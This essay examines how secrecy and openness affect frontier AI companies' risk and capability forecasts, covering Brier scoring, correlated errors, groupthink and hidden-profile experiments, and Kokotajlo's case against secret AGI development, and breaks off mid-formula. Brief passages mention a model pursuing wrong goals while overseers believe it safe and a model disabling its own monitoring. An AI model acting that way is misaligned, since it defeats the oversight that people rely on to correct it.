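# Secrecy and openness in how frontier AI companies forecast risk

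## What AI companies forecast, who sees it, and how a forecast is scored

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They regularly try to predict what their next models will be able to do and what could go wrong once people use them. Some of these predictions appear in published policies, safety reports and interviews, but most stay inside the company.

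People disagree about how open AI companies should be. In *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Transformer argued that openness lets outside experts catch mistakes in a company's safety testing and lets society prepare for a dangerous ability before it arrives. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) also call for more oversight, but they warn that rivals, hackers and foreign governments want to steal what the companies have, so any openness has to protect the valuable parts.

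Secrecy could affect how accurate insiders' forecasts are, what the company decides based on them, and how accurate outsiders' forecasts are (those of regulators, other companies, biosecurity experts and the public). The company's decisions matter because an accurate warning protects people only if someone acts on it. Secrecy could easily help in one of these ways and hurt in another. For example, a company that publishes nothing might forecast well but leave governments to be surprised, while publishing everything might make its staff more careful about what they write down.

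### What the companies predict

The narrowest forecasts predict the score that a coming model will get on a given test. Developers can test a model while they are still training it and extrapolate from the results. One common measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes how some developers watch such measures during training for sudden jumps. It also says that the science of capability prediction "remains nascent", and that nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular test will translate into ability in the real world.

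Predicting a date is harder than predicting a score. The most important date is when a model will cross a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that a company has named in advance as requiring stronger safeguards. In 2025, Google warned that its Gemini models could reach such a level for cybersecurity in the "next few months", according to Transformer. Both kinds of prediction are capability forecasts, since they concern what AI systems will be able to do.

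A risk forecast estimates how likely a harm is, what form it will take, or when it will come. Companies mostly give these forecasts in words rather than numbers. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Individual employees are sometimes blunter. One Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. OpenAI defines harm more precisely in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. The company estimates both the severity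 and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model.

A risk forecast combines a capability forecast with several guesses. To get from "the model can help a novice make a pathogen" to the probability of an attack, a forecaster must also estimate how many people might try, how likely they are to want to, and how often they would succeed outside a test. The Frontier Model Forum lists such inputs and says there is no consensus on how to turn test results into estimates of real-world risk. So a company could predict its models' test scores very well and still be badly wrong about the harm they will cause.

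### Why safety frameworks call for forecasts

A safety framework is a company's published policy on capability thresholds, testing and safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Another covers models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost. Crossing a threshold does not automatically trigger every safeguard. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the stricter recommendations if other companies do not.

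OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, but it needs them during development if a model reaches Critical, whether or not it plans a release. A company that waits for a finished model's test results before it starts on Critical-level security therefore starts too late. In the first version of the framework, in December 2023, OpenAI said it forecasts risks "so that we can develop lead times on safety and security measures."

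Anthropic has told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions.

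### Who sees a forecast

Secrecy comes in degrees, and most company forecasts sit somewhere between a locked drawer and a press release.

In the most closed arrangement, a forecast stays within one team or committee. At OpenAI, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the company's threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for outside validation of these models, on the grounds that consulting experts while drafting them is different from having experts check the finished versions.

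A company can also let all its staff see a forecast, though usually with some limits. Anthropic commits to showing at least 200 employees the unredacted version of its risk reports, where it estimates the dangers of its models. The rest of its regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions.

Rival companies could pool forecasts without publishing them. The European Commission's code lets a company's date estimates draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts produced with other developers. Pooling is commercially awkward, because competitors are among the people from whom a company most wants to withhold its forecasts.

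Companies also disclose some material in confidence to a regulator or a reviewer. Signatories of the European code give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its public summary. Reviewers work under terms that the company sets. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, assessed an internal Anthropic document. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

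A company may publish after a delay or at once. Anthropic's policy is to issue a risk report every three to six months, covering its models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a conclusion the company had reached "last night": it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had Critical cyber capabilities. This was a judgement about an existing model, but for people outside OpenAI it served as a forecast of what would soon be on the market.

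The Astra case also shows that a company can share a forecast without the evidence for it, or the reverse. Delaney and Acharya note that companies use major models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. An outsider who hears the forecast but cannot use the model has to take much on trust.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. One forecast cannot show whether someone is calibrated, because an event with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five.

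The Brier score puts a number on accuracy. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers "50%" to everything scores 0.25 no matter what happens.

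Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% scores 0.98, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.36, and lower scores are better. Squaring also gives forecasters who expect to be scored a reason to state their real beliefs. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

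A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If five of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another forecaster gives 80% to five of the events, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.16, because the forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. Inside knowledge ought to help forecasters do this.

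Some company forecasts are easier to score than others. Predicted test scores can be compared directly with the actual ones. A predicted date can be scored once it is rephrased as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model will cross the threshold by the end of June. A Brier score requires a numerical probability, so it can't be computed for a forecast of "low". Anthropic's well-known prediction of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 has the same problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises the question of what probability the company attaches to the prediction, and finds that some of the company's statements sound like more than 50%. If the prediction fails, a forecaster who meant 60% gets a Brier score of 0.36, while one who meant 90% gets 0.81.

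Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to score. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance this year, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.01. Both scores look excellent, and the outcome gives almost no evidence about which forecaster was right, even though the two forecasts would justify very different precautions.

### Why company forecasts are hard to score

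The first problem for outsiders who try to grade the companies is that the forecasts that become public are not a random sample of those a company made. If a company gives ten events an 80% chance each and eight of them happen, its true score is 0.16. If it publishes only five of the eight successes, its public score is 0.04, which makes its forecasters look much better than they are. If only the two misses and two of the successes become public, perhaps through a leak, the public score is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by giving every event a 50% chance.

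This bias can arise without anyone intending it. Anthropic reserves the right to redact its risk reports for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, and to keep dangerous information from spreading, but it commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the August 2026 report moderately reassuring, but he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this held only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it." The bias can also favor alarming results. OpenAI announced its Astra result because it was startling, and it would probably not have published a separate post about a test that comfortably ruled out Critical capabilities.

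The company also often decides whether its own forecast came true. "The AI companies kind of both do the homework and grade the homework," Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer. OpenAI ultimately decides whether a model has reached a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be justified, since early definitions of abilities that nobody has yet seen tend to be vague. But they may make it unclear whether a forecast of when a model would cross the old threshold was right.

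Forecasts are also harder to score when a company classifies its models cautiously. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. That is a sensible safety rule, but if someone at OpenAI had predicted "no Critical cyber model before 2027", it would be hard to say whether the Astra announcement proved that person wrong. Redwood Research also points out that outsiders judging Anthropic's 2027 prediction on public evidence may have to wait longer if the most powerful models stay inside the company.

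One partial remedy is to write down the test and the pass mark beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers may do this to stop anyone from adjusting the criteria after seeing the results, but adds that people often discover a test's flaws only while running it. Another is to let an outsider check the reasoning. METR did this for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this." A score alone would not have shown that problem, because a forecaster can be right for poor reasons.

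Finally, a warning can prevent the event it predicts. After its finding about Astra, OpenAI tightened access to networks and tools, put monitors on the model's activity, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Suppose an analyst had put the chance of a serious incident at 30% and these measures cut it to 2%. If nothing happens, the analyst scores 0.09, which is worse than the 0.0004 scored by a colleague who said 2% all along. The more effective the company's response, the more likely the analyst is to get the worse score.

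Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by making the prediction conditional, for instance "30% if we deploy without new safeguards". But once the company adds the safeguards, nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so the forecast can't be scored. Capability forecasts are less affected, because a warning usually changes what people do with a model more than what the model can do. A warning can still make some of them wrong. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release over the cyber finding, which could have upset a prediction of the public release date but not one of the model's test scores.

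## Models and experiments on how secrecy changes a group's forecasts

Outsiders can score few company forecasts, so much of the evidence about secrecy comes from elsewhere, mainly from the mathematics of averaging and from experiments on students, volunteers and AI models. None of the experiments below took place inside a frontier AI company, but they are still useful because the researchers varied who saw which evidence, who talked to whom and who was watching, all of which secrecy also affects.

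### Shared errors

An average of several people's forecasts is usually more accurate than one person's, because some guess too high, others guess too low, and the errors partly cancel. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel, and secrecy probably makes them more common. Employees of one company look at the same test results and use the same unreleased models, and nobody from outside can point out what they have all missed.

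Suppose n people forecast a number, such as how many months it will take for a model to cross a capability threshold. Their forecasts are unbiased, meaning that nobody tends to guess too high or too low. The typical size of one person's error is s, so each error has variance s². The correlation between any two people's errors is r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. The average of their forecasts then has an expected squared error of

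s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The formula comes from adding up the n errors. The variance of the total has n terms of s², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of r × s², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing it by n² gives the variance of the average, which is the formula. As the group grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r does not change. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, uses an equivalent formula and points out that the error never falls below r × s², however many experts someone consults.

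Here is an example with made-up numbers. Insiders know more, so their s is 1, while the outsiders' s is 1.3. But insiders also have more errors in common, so their r is 0.6, while the outsiders' r is 0.2.

| Whose forecasts go into the average | Expected squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 20 insiders | 0.62 |
| 200 insiders | 0.60 |
| 20 outsiders | 0.41 |
| 20 insiders, plus one outsider who gets 27% of the weight | 0.45 |
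| 20 insiders and 20 outsiders, with equal weight for each group | 0.26 |

The outsiders' average is more accurate than the insiders', even though any one insider is more accurate than any one outsider. Hiring another 180 insiders barely improves the insiders' average. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) convert a set of related sources into the smaller number of independent ones that would be equally informative. By that measure, the 20 insiders are about as informative as 1.6 independent insiders.

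If the insiders' s falls below about 0.81, their average beats the outsiders'. A value that low seems quite plausible for a forecast of the next model's test scores, since only insiders have measurements from the training run. It seems less plausible for a forecast of harm, because a company has no special knowledge of how many people would attempt an attack.

Combining the groups gives the best result in the table, 0.26. This figure assumes that the insiders' average error is uncorrelated with the outsiders', which is optimistic because both groups read much of the same public research. But the combination still beats the outsiders alone as long as the correlation between the two average errors is below about 0.6.

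Even one independent outsider helps a lot in this example, despite being less accurate than every insider. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) reach the similar general conclusion that a less skilled judge can be a better addition to a group than a more skilled one who thinks like everyone else. They also find that averaging the members' judgments almost always beats trying to pick the best member, unless it is certain who that is.

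All of this assumes unbiased forecasts. If every forecaster has the same bias b, the squared error of their average rises by b², and adding more forecasters with that bias doesn't reduce the increase. If the insiders all underestimate the risk by 0.5, perhaps because they want their product to be safe, their squared error rises from 0.62 to 0.87. Mixing in unbiased outsiders halves the bias and gives a combined error of about 0.32. But if the outsiders share the insiders' bias, the combined error is about 0.51, and openness between the two groups would not reveal the problem. Davis-Stober and colleagues found something like this when they reanalyzed an experiment in which researchers had given sports bettors misleading information. The crowd still did better than its typical member, but it wasn't particularly accurate.

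When a company publishes its test results, s and r also change for outsiders. They know more, so s falls, but they all rely on the same document, so r rises. If s falls from 1.3 to 1, their average forecast improves only if r stays below about 0.37. If r rises to 0.5, the error of the average goes from 0.41 to about 0.53, even though each outsider has become more accurate. This is a reason to be careful about treating agreement among readers of a company's report as confirmation of the report. The higher error doesn't justify keeping outsiders ignorant, because someone who knows that 20 forecasts rest on the same document can avoid counting it 20 times.

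Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested what happens when forecasters see different evidence. Three copies of a language model answered 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using up to 30 documents for each question. In one version, every copy read every document. In another, all three read the most relevant half and split the rest between them, so each copy read less. The copies then saw each other's forecasts and reasons and forecast again. Splitting the evidence improved the Brier score from 0.193 to 0.178 (lower is better).

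The benefit disappeared when the copies exchanged only probabilities, without reasons (0.211). It also disappeared after a third round of forecasts (0.196), which Li and colleagues attribute to the copies drifting towards a consensus. These differences are fairly small. When the researchers repeated their main experiment with several models, the scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.009. Copies of a language model may also behave quite differently from human colleagues. Still, the result suggests that need-to-know rules inside a company could help by keeping teams from all thinking alike, provided that the teams can explain their reasoning to each other, which strict secrecy between teams often forbids.

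### Groupthink

So far, r has been a fixed number. Groupthink is a theory about why r might be high in some groups. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea in 1971 to explain disasters such as the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba. Janis thought a close-knit group under stress would value agreement so much that its members would stop criticizing bad plans.

According to Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022), Janis proposed cohesion as the main cause of groupthink. The other causes he proposed are isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred option, the lack of a methodical procedure, members with similar backgrounds and beliefs, and stress from outside threats or recent failures. Janis described eight symptoms. Members think the group is invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They put pressure on dissenters,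 keep their own doubts quiet and believe that everyone agrees. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.

This list could describe a secretive AI company, but it could also describe many other groups, including successful ones. The evidence for the theory as a whole is poor. Aldag reports that Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions in an experiment published in 2000. The results supported two of them, and seven relationships were significant in the direction opposite to the one predicted. Aldag thinks the theory has survived mostly because it makes a good story.

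The evidence supports some parts of the theory better than others. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed 11 laboratory studies and a larger number of historical case studies. Cohesion, which Janis considered the most important cause, had little effect in the laboratory, and in some studies members of cohesive groups censored themselves less. Leadership had a more consistent effect. When leaders announced or pushed a preferred solution, groups usually shared fewer facts, considered fewer options and went along with the leader. In one of these studies, members accepted a directive leader's solution but privately agreed with it less.

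The cause of groupthink closest to secrecy is isolation from outsiders, and Esser found only one laboratory study of it. Isolated groups considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions, as Janis predicted, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, the opposite of what he predicted. One reanalysis of the historical cases found that isolation was among the best predictors of groupthink, along with a leader who pushed a preferred option and members with similar backgrounds. It covered only eight decisions, most of which researchers had picked because they went badly.

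Janis's favorite example of good decision-making is the secret meetings in October 1962 at which President Kennedy's advisers decided how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. They considered the alternatives carefully and eventually chose a naval blockade. Much the same government had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion the year before, also in secret, so something other than secrecy must explain the difference. Esser's review points to how leaders behave and whether the group follows a methodical procedure. A company can improve both without publishing anything, although outsiders can't easily check whether it has.

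### Facts that only one person knows

A group can also make a bad forecast when no one suppresses doubts. Suppose three teams are deciding whether a model is safe to deploy, and together they have six warnings and three reassuring results. Every team knows all three reassuring results, but each knows only two of the warnings, and no two teams know the same warning. Each team therefore sees three reasons to deploy and two not to, even though the teams together have twice as many warnings as reassuring results.

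Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives the same arithmetic for a choice between two candidates. In principle, the teams could solve the problem just by talking to each other, but people often choose wrongly even after they talk.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) is the classic demonstration. Students read about three imaginary candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while the others each had four good and four bad. The rest of the information was neutral. In 18 groups, every member read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. Between them the members knew everything, but only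 18% of these groups chose A.

Stasser and Titus had warned all the students that the others might have different information, but the warning didn't help much. In the groups with split information, support for A fell a little during the discussion, from 25% to 20% in one version of the experiment and from 21% to 17% in another. The second version gave members conflicting first impressions of the other two candidates, in the hope that disagreement would make them examine the candidates more closely, but these groups didn't choose A any more often. The seven groups that did choose A each happened to have at least two members who already preferred A when the discussion began.

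Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one member of a four-person group comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76). People also tend to mention facts that support what they already believe. So discussion mostly repeats what everyone knew, and everyone becomes more confident.

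Later experiments found the same pattern. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of these studies in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when it depended on unshared information than when every member had all the information. Larger groups spent a larger share of their discussion on shared information. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, researchers gave members the same preferences and paid them for good choices, and most groups still chose the worse option. This suggests that students' indifference to imaginary candidates isn't the whole explanation.

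Secrecy inside a company could make this problem worse. If the cybersecurity and biology teams can't see each other's results, each will have warnings that the other lacks. Secrecy towards the outside world divides knowledge in a similar way on a larger scale, since the company knows about its model while a hospital or a police force knows about the ways people cause harm. But publishing everything might not be enough, because the students in the experiments didn't share all they knew even though they were free to.

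Telling people to argue helps somewhat. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups in which someone had to argue against the favored option made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make it harder to act on the decision. Familiarity can help too. In Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale's *Group composition and decision making*, groups tried to identify the suspect in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but when each member had some unique clues, the best groups contained people who knew each other, because they pooled what they knew. This is some of the better evidence for a closed group, because it suggests that trusted colleagues may tell each other things they wouldn't mention to strangers.

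### When forecasters see each other's forecasts

Openness can also worsen a crowd's judgment. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked students factual questions and let some of them see other people's answers before revising their own. The answers became more alike, but the group didn't become reliably more accurate. Seeing others agree also made people more confident. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite this result as evidence that access to other people's predictions can damage a crowd's performance. If this applies to AI forecasting, insiders and outsiders should forecast separately before comparing their forecasts.

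In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola disputed the general lesson. They put people into online networks and let them see their neighbors' estimates. When everyone had the same number of neighbors, people's estimates became more alike, and the group's average became more accurate because people with worse estimates tended to revise them more. When everyone else could see the estimate of one person at the center of the network, the group moved towards that estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

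The two findings are compatible. Talking raises r because people become more alike, but it may also lower s because the least accurate people learn the most. The net effect depends on which change is bigger, which seems to depend heavily on who listens to whom.

Fernandes gives an example of how the person at the center of a network can distort a group's average forecast. Three experts forecast 1, 3 and 5, so their average is 3. They stand in a line, and each one averages their own forecast with those of their immediate neighbors. If the expert who said 5 stands in the middle, the new forecasts are 3, 3 and 4, and the average rises to about 3.3. If the expert who said 1 stands in the middle, the average falls to about 2.7. Everyone hears the person in the middle, so that person's forecast counts for more, even though nobody is biased or dishonest. In Fernandes' general model, the distortion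 is smallest when everyone communicates with the same number of people. Among sparsely connected groups, it is largest when all communication runs through one person.

Secrecy tends to centralize communication within a company. If only a chief executive or a small committee can see what every team has found, they become the center of the company's network. The company could then have hundreds of staff with good independent judgment and still produce a forecast that mostly reflects one person's opinion. Public disclosure doesn't necessarily fix this, because a famous company's published forecast can become the center of a much larger network.

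### Forecasting for an audience

People may forecast differently if they know that others will see the result. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that having to justify a judgment improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People need to learn before they make up their minds that they will have to explain themselves, because those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said. They also shouldn't know what the audience believes, because those who do tend to move towards its view. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for an explanation, and it should care about how people reasoned rather than which answer they reached.

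A company that publishes a risk forecast meets few of these conditions. It knows roughly what investors, regulators and critics each want to hear, and it often publishes after it has decided what to do. Review by an expert who reads the analysis early and asks about the reasoning comes much closer to meeting them.

Experiments in Esser's review also gave mixed results. In a 1991 study, groups that had to account for their decisions found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and made better and less risky decisions. A follow-up found similar effects for groups of men but not for groups of women. In another experiment, researchers told some groups that they would be filmed, and that training classes would watch the film if the group did badly. These groups rationalized their decisions more, and the cohesive ones made poor decisions. Groups under the same threat did better if the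 researchers gave them an excuse for failing. Expecting public embarrassment seems to be a worse incentive than expecting to have to explain a decision.

Prat's model in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) describes an expert who wants to look competent. Letting the audience see how things turn out helps, but letting it see what the expert recommended can hurt, because the expert may then ignore useful private evidence and do what people expect a competent expert to do.

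A simplified example shows how this could happen. Before anyone looks at a new model, there is a 30% chance that it has crossed a threshold. Half of all forecasters are able and always see the correct answer. The other half see a random answer that is right half the time. Forecasters don't know which kind they are. If a forecaster sees the answer that the model has crossed the threshold, the chance that it has is about 56%, so an honest forecaster would say that it has.

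Now suppose the audience sees the forecast but never learns the truth. Able forecasters say "crossed" only 30% of the time, while poor ones say it 50% of the time. If the audience expects honesty, it will give someone who says "crossed" a 38% chance of being able, and someone who says "not crossed" a 58% chance. Any forecaster who cares about reputation should therefore say "not crossed", whatever the evidence.

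The incentive changes if the truth comes out later. Someone whose forecast was right then has a 67% chance of being an able forecaster, and someone who was wrong has no chance. A forecaster who sees signs of danger can expect a reputation of 38% after honestly saying "crossed" and 29% after saying "not crossed", so honesty gives the better expected reputation.

This suggests that publication should work better for some company forecasts than others. Publishing a predicted test score rewards accuracy because the prediction can soon be checked. A 2% estimate of the chance of a catastrophe may never be clearly right or wrong, so publishing it may reward whatever sounds reasonable, and the details of the reasoning are more useful to an audience than the number. Central banks that began to release transcripts of their meetings provide a real-world test of Prat's model, though it is harder there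 to separate conformity from better preparation.

The best experimental evidence on teams comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) recommends such contests to increase transparency and improve debate. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports a two-year experiment in the tournament, with 199 questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

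In the first year, they randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of the crowd's forecasts, or to work in teams of up to 25 who discussed the questions on a website. The teams were the most accurate, and those who saw the crowd's forecasts beat those who worked entirely alone. For forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question by people without training in probability, the average scores were 0.33 for team members, 0.39 for those who saw the crowd's forecasts and 0.40 for those who worked entirely alone. Lower scores are better. The scale here runs from 0 to 2, so scores on yes-or-no questions are twice what the formula used earlier would give.

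In the second year, the researchers put 60 of the best forecasters into elite teams, which did better still. Mellers and colleagues conclude that their results strongly contradict the view that forecasters should work independently.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The researchers had also taught team members how to give constructive criticism and demand good evidence, so discussion wasn't the only difference. They also compared the average accuracy of individuals, whereas the shared-error formula applies to the accuracy of the group's average forecast. Team members could all become more accurate while their mistakes became more alike. One question that shows this risk asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. A fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer in December, which surprised almost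 everyone. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people who worked alone.

These teams discussed the questions among themselves but knew their forecasts would be scored. Leaderboards showed the top forecasters' scores, and team members saw their team's score. They were paid the same whether or not they were accurate, and nobody's career depended on the answer being "safe". So a closed group can forecast very well if it gets clear feedback and has little reason to prefer one answer, but a frontier AI company's risk forecasters often have neither advantage.

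### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued that secrecy damages judgment. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project, considers what would happen if a company built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo estimated that companies already had new AI abilities for about three to nine months before announcing them. He expected the gap to grow because leaders would fear public anger, competitors and government intervention, and because AI could replace many of the staff who would otherwise need to know.

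In this scenario, a few dozen people end up having to work out whether the system is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials reads their reports and decides which worries to take seriously. These officials would hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one might leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome is a system that pursues the wrong goals while the people in charge believe it is safe, partly because they want to.

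Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because it might speed up a race between developers, but came to think that rivals would race about as hard anyway. Under Kokotajlo's proposal, a company would keep its model secure but publish the model's abilities and the safety case, which is the company's argument that the model is not dangerous. The company would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally, and would let employees criticize the safety case in public without asking permission. Kokotajlo expects this to bring "10x-1000x more brainpower" to the problem.

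The shared-error formula only partly supports that number. If 50 people with r = 0.6 and s = 1 make a forecast, the expected squared error of their average is 0.608. With 50,000 similar people, a thousand times as many, it is 0.600. Adding more people of the same kind therefore barely improves the average. Openness helps because it brings in people who make different mistakes, and a much smaller number of them could provide most of the benefit.

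But checking a safety case is more like looking for a bug than like averaging, because one person who finds it may be enough. If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of finding a serious flaw, 30 reviewers have a 26% chance of finding it, and 300 have a 95% chance. Adding reviewers therefore helps a lot until the flaw is almost certain to be found. Kokotajlo's argument is much stronger for this kind of work than for estimating the overall probability of disaster.

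The hidden-profile experiments suggest that the benefit of openness also depends on whether outsiders can prove their claims. Stasser and Titus deliberately studied questions of judgment, which have no agreed method for proving an answer correct, and a lone member with the right information often failed to change the group's mind. A company can check an outside researcher's demonstration that a model disables its own monitoring, but its decision-makers may give little weight to a good argument that the company is too optimistic, especially if they have already formed a view. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small and biased group would still make the decisions, but hopes that a wider conversation would inform them better. Openness could therefore improve the public's forecasts, and perhaps the company's, without changing what the company does.

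Readers who replied to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on LessWrong raised other doubts. One asked whether there would be much of a secret, since everyone already knows which problems stand between current models and AGI, such as memory and longer tasks. If so, outsiders may already forecast capabilities nearly as well as insiders, though they still couldn't judge whether a particular hidden model is trustworthy. Another thought that investors and people in the industry roughly know what is going on, but others can dismiss their warnings as hype because no credible source confirms them. On that view, openness would do less to change what experts believe than to get people to act on it. Others worried that openness would enable misuse or help competitors.

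The most serious argument that secrecy improves judgment is that people speak more candidly in private. An employee may hesitate to write "this could kill people" in a document that journalists and lawyers will read. Prat's model and the experiment with the training film both support this worry, and the teams in the Good Judgment Project show that closed discussion can work well. If a company published every internal argument, its staff might have their real arguments in unrecorded conversations instead.

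Employees who forecast in private still have an audience in their boss, who decides on their pay and promotion. In the experiments that Esser reviewed, directive leaders reduced the number of facts and options that groups discussed, even without a public audience. These experiments don't show whether AI company employees feel free to disagree in private. Kokotajlo's proposal to let employees criticize the safety case publicly would give some of them a way around a leader who doesn't want to listen, but it would do little for those who fear for their jobs. A company could also keep its discussions private while publishing the final forecast and the main evidence for it. The argument that privacy encourages candor is strongest against publishing who said what, and much weaker against publishing test results that anyone with access to the model could check.

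## Company forecasts of capabilities set against what happened

Experiments on students and volunteers give only indirect evidence about frontier AI companies. A more direct test is to compare the companies' own capability forecasts with what happened. Few forecasts can be tested this way, because they must have been made before the outcome and have since become public. The cases below range from OpenAI's predictions about GPT-4 to Anthropic's recent judgments about how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

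### GPT-4's loss and coding scores

The best-documented success comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used much smaller models to predict some of GPT-4's results before its training finished. It kept the predictions private until March 2023, when it published them with the outcomes.

One prediction concerned GPT-4's final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). OpenAI tested this on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the training run started, using models trained with about 10,000 times less computing power, and assumed that loss follows the formula

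L(C) = aCᵇ + c

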